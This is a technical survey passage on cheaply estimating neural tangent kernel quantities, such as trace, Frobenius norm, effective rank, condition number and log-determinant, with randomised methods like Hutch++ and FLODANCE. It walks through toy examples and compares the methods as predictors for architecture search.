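Every vᵢ² is 1, so the first sum is the trace. Each product vᵢvⱼ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the second sum averages to zero. The average of vᵀKv over many draws therefore approaches the trace.

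The entries of K are inner products of gradients, which means that

vᵀKv = ‖ Σᵢ vᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ‖²

The sum on the right is the gradient of Σ vᵢ f(xᵢ), so each sample takes one backward pass through the batch. In the toy model, the gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). For v = (1, 1), their weighted sum is (2, 1, 1), with squared length 6. For v = (1, −1), it is (0, 1, −1), with squared length 2. The other two sign vectors give the same values, so the average is 4, which equals the trace.

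A single sample can be far from the true trace. The standard error of an average over s samples is at most √(2/s) times the kernel's Frobenius norm. That norm never exceeds the trace, but it comes close when one eigenvalue dominates, and reducing the standard error to 1 per cent of the trace can then require 20,000 samples.

For a small classifier, the exact trace is often the better choice. If the network processes each image separately, the exact trace needs one gradient per image and class. With ten classes, that is about as much arithmetic as ten backward passes through the batch, while an estimate from ten random samples could still have a standard error of 45 per cent. The exact trace takes far more computation with batch normalisation in training mode, because each output then depends on the whole batch. With 32 images and ten classes, it would take 320 passes through the batch.

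When there are many classes and the images are independent, a program can use random signs for the classes only. For each image, it multiplies the outputs by random signs, sums them and computes the squared length of that sum's gradient. It then adds the squared lengths across images. The only error comes from kernel entries that link different outputs on the same image, and these are small in a wide, untrained network.

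### Hutch++

Large eigenvalues cause most of the error in Hutchinson's estimator. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, therefore measure the part of the trace that comes from them exactly and estimate only the rest. Their method divides its products with K equally among three steps:

1. It multiplies K by several random sign vectors. The kernel stretches each vector most along the leading eigenvectors, so the results lie mostly in those directions. The program turns them into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, Q.
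2. It computes the trace of QᵀKQ, which is the part of the trace in those directions.
3. It draws new random vectors, removes everything that lies along Q and applies Hutchinson's estimator to what is left.

Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, so its trace is 200. Its Frobenius norm is 100.5, and a single Hutchinson sample can have a standard error of 142. Removing the large eigenvalue reduces the norm to 10 and the standard error to 14. Reaching a standard error of 2, which is 1 per cent of the original trace, then takes about 50 samples instead of 5,000.

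The method helps even when no single eigenvalue stands out. After the k largest eigenvalues are removed, the Frobenius norm of what remains is at most the trace divided by √k. Meyer and colleagues used this bound to prove that reaching a relative error of ε takes a number of matrix-vector products proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for Hutchinson's estimator. They also proved that no method based on such products can do much better in the worst case. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) adds one version that runs until it reaches a chosen accuracy and another that needs one pass over the matrix instead of two.

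Hazelden (2025) applied Hutch++ to the empirical NTK in *Fast Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment, Norm and Effective Rank via Trace Estimation*. Multiplying K by a vector takes one backward and one forward pass. Hazelden also tested one-sided estimators, which need only one kind of pass. The backward version is close to Hutchinson's estimator. The forward version moves all the parameters along a random sign vector p and measures the squared length of the change in the outputs. In the toy model, the outputs change by p₁ + p₂ and p₁ + p₃. The sum of their squares is 8, 4, 4 or 0, depending on the signs, and again averages 4.

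The first test used a fully connected network with 15 layers of 64 units and 50 random inputs, so the kernel had 3,200 rows. Computing the exact trace took 1.96 seconds. Hutch++ was 33 times as fast, taking about 0.06 seconds to estimate the trace with a relative error below one in a million. With fewer than 100 samples, the backward version was the most accurate for its running time.

The second test tracked all the internal states of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. With 64 units, 15 steps and 50 sequences, the kernel had 48,000 rows, but the network had only 14,592 parameters. The exact trace took 26 minutes to compute. The forward version came within 1 per cent in less than 0.1 seconds, because it samples the smaller space of parameters. Hutch++ came within 0.01 per cent in about 10 seconds.

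These speed-ups are partly due to a slow baseline. Hazelden computed the exact trace with one product per row, and each product involved all 50 inputs. But the inputs are independent, so each row needs a backward pass for only one input. In the first test, this takes as much arithmetic as 64 backward passes through the batch, while Hutch++ used about 600 products. This exact method would therefore have needed less arithmetic than Hutch++.

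### Norms and alignment

There is more reason to use random vectors for the Frobenius norm, because it depends on every pair of inputs. The average of ‖Kv‖² over random sign vectors v is the squared Frobenius norm. In the toy model, Kv is (3, 3) or (1, −1), up to sign, so the average is (18 + 2)/2 = 10, which matches the exact value.

Hazelden tested this on a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits, using 512 test images and a kernel with 5,120 rows. Hutch++ estimated the squared Frobenius norm to within 1 per cent from 60 samples, in about 1 per cent of the time needed for the exact calculation. It did about as well on the cosine similarity between the initial kernel and the after-kernel, which measures how far training changed the kernel. For both quantities, reducing the error to 0.01 per cent took 7.5 per cent of the exact running time.

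Label-gradient alignment is easier still, because the labels take the place of the random vector. With two classes, yᵀKy is the squared length of Σ yᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so one backward pass gives it exactly. With more classes, the sum that compares K with the label matrix L is

Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ = 2 Σ_c ‖ g_c ‖² − ‖ Σ_c g_c ‖²

where g_c is the sum of the gradients of all images in class c. One backward pass per class is enough. The normalised score also needs the mean entry, which follows from the same sums, and the Frobenius norm, which is the only part that a program has to estimate.

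In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) turned these estimators into a software library, gentk. It estimates a kernel's trace, norm, similarity to another kernel and leading eigenvectors using only the kernel's effect on vectors. It can also average the kernel over one kind of row, such as hidden units, to get a matrix small enough to build. They used it on recurrent networks up to 5,632 units wide and on pretrained language models with up to 410 million parameters. They warn that Hutch++ loses accuracy when many eigenvalues are similar in size. The library makes it practical to measure the kernels of large models, but they did not use it to rank architectures.

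### Effective rank

The effective rank measures how many eigenvalues contribute substantially to the kernel:

r = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ² = trace² / (Frobenius norm)²

This is the participation ratio that InTrain applies to a network's features. It equals the number of rows if all the eigenvalues are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. For the toy model it is 4²/10 = 1.6. In Hazelden's digit experiment, Hutch++ estimated it to within 1 per cent about 100 times as fast as the exact calculation. (The formula for the one-sided version in Hazelden's appendix omits the square on the trace, and would give 0.4 for the toy model.)

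Shukla (2025), in *The Spectral Dimension of NTKs is Constant*, proved that the expected effective rank approaches a constant as the dataset grows. With n images, the trace is a sum of n diagonal entries, so its square grows as n². The squared Frobenius norm is a sum over n² entries, nearly all of them off the diagonal, and also grows as n². The ratio therefore approaches

r∞ = (average K(x, x))² / average K(x, x′)²

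where x and x′ are independent images. The theorem covers the infinite-width NTK at initialisation, with one kernel value per pair of images. It requires independent draws from a single distribution and kernel values that are rarely extreme. Shukla extends it to finite networks by assuming, not proving, that their kernels differ from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order 1/√width.

The limit depends only on averages over images and pairs of images, so a random sample is enough to estimate it. Shukla used 800 single images and 3,000 pairs, took random combinations of the outputs, and compressed each gradient to 128 numbers. Squaring a noisy kernel value makes the estimate of the squared Frobenius norm too large on average, although it is supposed to be unbiased, so the method slightly understates the effective rank.

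For untrained residual networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, the effective rank stayed between 1.0 and 1.3 as the number of images rose from 1,000 to 50,000. With all 50,000 images, it was 1.137 for a 20-layer network and 1.145 for one twice as wide. This difference is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

An effective rank of 1.14 means that the largest eigenvalue makes up between 88 and 94 per cent of the trace. In the handwritten digits that Jacot and colleagues studied, the leading eigenvector was nearly constant across images, so it did not help to tell classes apart. If that is also true here, the effective rank mostly measures the size of a component that is irrelevant to classification.

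This makes effective rank an unpromising score for architectures. The predicted limits for Shukla's four networks ranged from 1.04 to 1.16, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.10 between runs, so they give little basis for ranking the networks. Shukla did not compare the limits with the networks' accuracies. A high effective rank is also not necessarily good. It is highest when the kernel is a multiple of the identity matrix, and Xiao and colleagues found that networks close to that state memorise their training images and perform at chance on new ones. Removing the mean from the kernel first, as label-gradient alignment does, might make the measure more informative.

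### Why the smallest eigenvalue is harder

The largest eigenvalue is easy to estimate with the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by K. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In the toy model, starting at (1, 0) gives (2, 1) and then (5, 4), which is close to the direction of the leading eigenvector, (1, 1). The eigenvalue estimates vᵀKv/vᵀv for these three vectors are 2, 2.8 and 2.98, and the true value is 3.

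The starting vector has to be random because a fixed one could have no component along the leading eigenvector, as (1, −1) would here. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) note in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that no known method without randomness is nearly as fast.

The smallest eigenvalue has almost no effect on kernel-vector products. Kernels with eigenvalues 3 and 0.01 and with eigenvalues 3 and 0.0001 have traces that differ by 0.3 per cent, yet their condition numbers are 300 and 30,000. The power method can find the smallest eigenvalue of K if it is applied to λ_max I − K, which reverses the order of the eigenvalues, but it converges very slowly. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the two smallest are 0.02 and 0.01, the last two become 99.98 and 99.99. Each step changes the relative weight of their eigenvectors by only 0.01 per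 cent, so separating them takes tens of thousands of steps.

Rounding adds a separate problem. *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws* (Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with two nearly identical gradients, (1, ε) and (1, 0), whose kernel matrix has rows (1 + ε², 1) and (1, 1). If ε is 0.0001, the condition number is about 400 million. But 1 + ε² rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores a matrix of ones, whose smallest eigenvalue is zero. The kernels of the trained networks in the paper's experiments had condition numbers above 10¹², and rounding to 32 bits could make small eigenvalues negative.

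For a batch of 32 images, the remedy for rounding error is to compute all the eigenvalues in 64-bit arithmetic. Working directly from the gradients is even safer, because the condition number of the gradient matrix is the square root of the kernel's.

A ridge also makes estimation easier. KARE needs the trace of (K/N + δI)⁻¹, and the ridge δ keeps every eigenvalue of K/N + δI at or above δ. Hutchinson's estimator can approximate this trace by solving one linear system per random vector. A standard iterative solver takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the square root of the condition number, so if the largest eigenvalue of K/N is 10 and the ridge is 0.001, a few hundred steps are enough. If the ridge is close to zero, the condition number can again be very large, and the solver then needs many more steps.

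### Errors from small batches

The condition number computed on a small batch is noisy, and it can never exceed that of the full dataset. The largest eigenvalue of K is the maximum of vᵀKv over vectors v of length 1, and the smallest eigenvalue is the minimum. Using a subset of the data restricts v to vectors that are zero outside that subset. With fewer vectors to choose from, the maximum cannot rise and the minimum cannot fall, so their ratio cannot increase.

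This follows from a more general result, eigenvalue interlacing. If we remove one input from a single-output kernel, each eigenvalue of the smaller kernel lies between two neighbouring eigenvalues of the original. With the third input, whose output is θ₁, the toy model's kernel has eigenvalues 3.73, 1 and 0.27. Without that input they are 3 and 1, and with only the first input the single eigenvalue is 2. The condition number therefore rises from 1 to 3 to 13.9 as the inputs are added.

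The size of the effect varies greatly between properties of the kernel. The table shows a simple case where the kernel value is 3 for each image paired with itself and 1 for each pair of different images.

| Images | Trace per image | Mean entry | Effective rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.50 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 32 | 3 | 1.06 | 7.2 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.00 | 8.9 | 501 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 25,001 |

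The trace per image does not depend on the batch size, and the mean entry and effective rank converge as the batch grows, but the condition number does not. It becomes infinite once the kernel has more rows than the network has parameters, because the gradients can't all be linearly independent. The kernel for the full CIFAR-10 training set with ten outputs has 500,000 rows, so its condition number is infinite for every network with fewer than 500,000 parameters.

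The condition number that TE-NAS computes from 32 images does not estimate the full dataset's condition number, and it can be compared between designs only if the batch size is the same. The score also depends on which images are in the batch, because two nearly identical images can push the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. Using the same images for every design and averaging over several batches reduces this source of error.

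### Log-determinants

The log-determinant of a kernel is the sum of the logarithms of its eigenvalues, or log 3 for the toy model. It appears in some bounds on test error and in the likelihood of the labels under the kernel, which statisticians use to choose between models. The small eigenvalues matter here too, because halving the smallest changes the log-determinant as much as halving the largest.

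Ameli and colleagues computed log-determinants for kernels too large to fit in memory. Their exact method, MEMDET, divides the matrix into blocks, keeps a few in memory at a time and stores the others on disk. The kernel of a trained ResNet-50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has 500,000 rows, and computing its log-determinant with MEMDET took 8.8 days and cost about $364.

Their second method, FLODANCE, extrapolates the determinant from a small subset of the images. For a network with one output, adding an image multiplies the determinant by the squared length of the part of its gradient perpendicular to all the earlier gradients. In the toy model, the determinant is 2 with the first input and 3 with both, so the factor is 1.5. This is the squared length of (½, −½, 1), the part of (1, 0, 1) perpendicular to (1, 1, 0). The factor shrinks as the dataset grows. The researchers assume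 that it falls as a power of the dataset size n, fit the power to the subset, and add the predicted logarithms of the remaining factors to the subset's log-determinant.

With 5,000 of the 50,000 images, FLODANCE took 1.5 hours and came within 0.02 per cent of MEMDET's result. With 500 images it took one minute and was 4 per cent off. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, a standard method based on products with random vectors, took 1.8 days and was 55 per cent off.

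That agreement is less conclusive than it looks, because the matrix was so large that MEMDET had to use 32-bit numbers. FLODANCE may have reproduced some of the rounding error along with the true value. Smaller tests that allowed 64-bit arithmetic show how large that error can be. The table gives the log-determinant per image, averaged over five trained networks. The ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet on handwritten digits.

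| | ResNet-9, 1,000 images | ResNet-9, 2,500 images | ResNet-18, 1,000 images | MobileNet, 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, 64-bit | −0.49 | −4.48 | −15.5 | −81.0 |
| Direct, 32-bit | 2.32 | 0.43 | −12.1 | −69.4 |
| FLODANCE, 500 images | 0.53 | −3.50 | −13.6 | −62.3 |
| Lanczos quadrature | 14.2 | 13.9 | −0.66 | −12.5 |
| Sum of logits | −13.9 | −16.2 | −14.9 | −19.9 |

The error in a single value is a poor guide to how well a method ranks designs, because ranking depends on the differences between values. On 1,000 images, the true log-determinants of ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 differ by 15.0. Lanczos quadrature misses both values by about 15, but its errors are nearly equal, so it estimates the gap at 14.9. The sum-of-logits approximation is the closest of all the methods for ResNet-18 but reduces the gap to 1.0. Two designs are too few to establish a pattern, and Ameli and colleagues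 did not test whether log-determinants predict accuracy.

### Whole spectra from a small sample

Every score that ignores labels could be computed from the full set of eigenvalues. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression*, estimate the distribution of a large matrix's eigenvalues from a random sample of its rows and the matching columns. Random-matrix theory describes how this distribution changes when only the sampled rows and columns are kept, and free decompression reverses the change. Under this method, the mean eigenvalue stays the same as the matrix grows, while the variance increases in proportion to the number of rows. In the kernel with 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, the mean is 3 at every size and the variance is the number of images minus one, which is almost proportional to the number of rows when the matrix is large.

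The method used 2,048 rows of the kernel of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 to predict the eigenvalue distribution for 50,000 rows. This took 26 seconds, compared with almost 19 hours for computing the eigenvalues directly. The predicted mean was 2.4 per cent off, and the predicted and actual distributions differed by 2.9 per cent in total variation, which is the share of eigenvalues one would have to move to make the distributions match.

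This does not give the condition number, because the researchers first removed the near-zero eigenvalues, about a tenth of the total. Removing them also required the full matrix, which the method is meant to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that the method still cannot handle very badly conditioned matrices.

*Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to eigenvalues that form several separate groups or span many orders of magnitude. The new version also tracks the edges of each group, and the ratio of the outermost edges would give the condition number. On a 64,000-row matrix from an image-generating model, most edges were accurate to about 1 per cent on a logarithmic scale. But the smallest eigenvalue departed from the prediction as it approached zero, and the researchers left that edge out of the error figures. They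 did not test the new version on an NTK. The theory also requires the random sample to be unrelated, in a technical sense, to the matrix's structure, which may not hold for every kernel.

### What each predictor requires

The table lists the main predictors and, for each, the method that estimates it reliably with the least computation. Each predictor's value also varies with the random initial weights or the training run.

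| Predictor | Quantity needed | Cheapest reliable estimate | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number (TE-NAS) | Largest and smallest eigenvalues | All eigenvalues for one small batch, in 64-bit arithmetic | Smallest eigenvalue; depends on batch size |
| Mean entry (KNAS) | Squared length of the average gradient | Exact, from one backward pass | Choice of batch |
| Trace norm (NASI) | Sum of squared gradient lengths | Exact with few classes; random signs over the outputs with many | Replacing it with the loss gradient of a batch |
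| κ/M (HNAS) | Condition number and trace | As for the two separately | Smallest eigenvalue |
| Frobenius norm | Sum of squared eigenvalues | Exact for a small batch; Hutch++ for a large one | Too few random vectors |
| Label-gradient alignment | Class sums of gradients, and the Frobenius norm | One backward pass per class, plus Hutch++ | Kernel still changing when measured |
| KARE or GCV | Kernel, labels and ridge | Exact solution on a few thousand images, one output | Very small ridge or sample |
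| Accuracy of kernel regression | Kernel between training and validation images | NNGP kernel, or NTK of one output, on a subset | Too few images |
| Takeuchi's ratio | Squared lengths of loss gradients | Separate gradients for a sample of images | Networks with few parameters per example |
| Effective rank | Trace and Frobenius norm | Random pairs of images | One eigenvalue dominates |
| Log-determinant | All eigenvalues | FLODANCE, from 500 to 5,000 images | Rounding of small eigenvalues |
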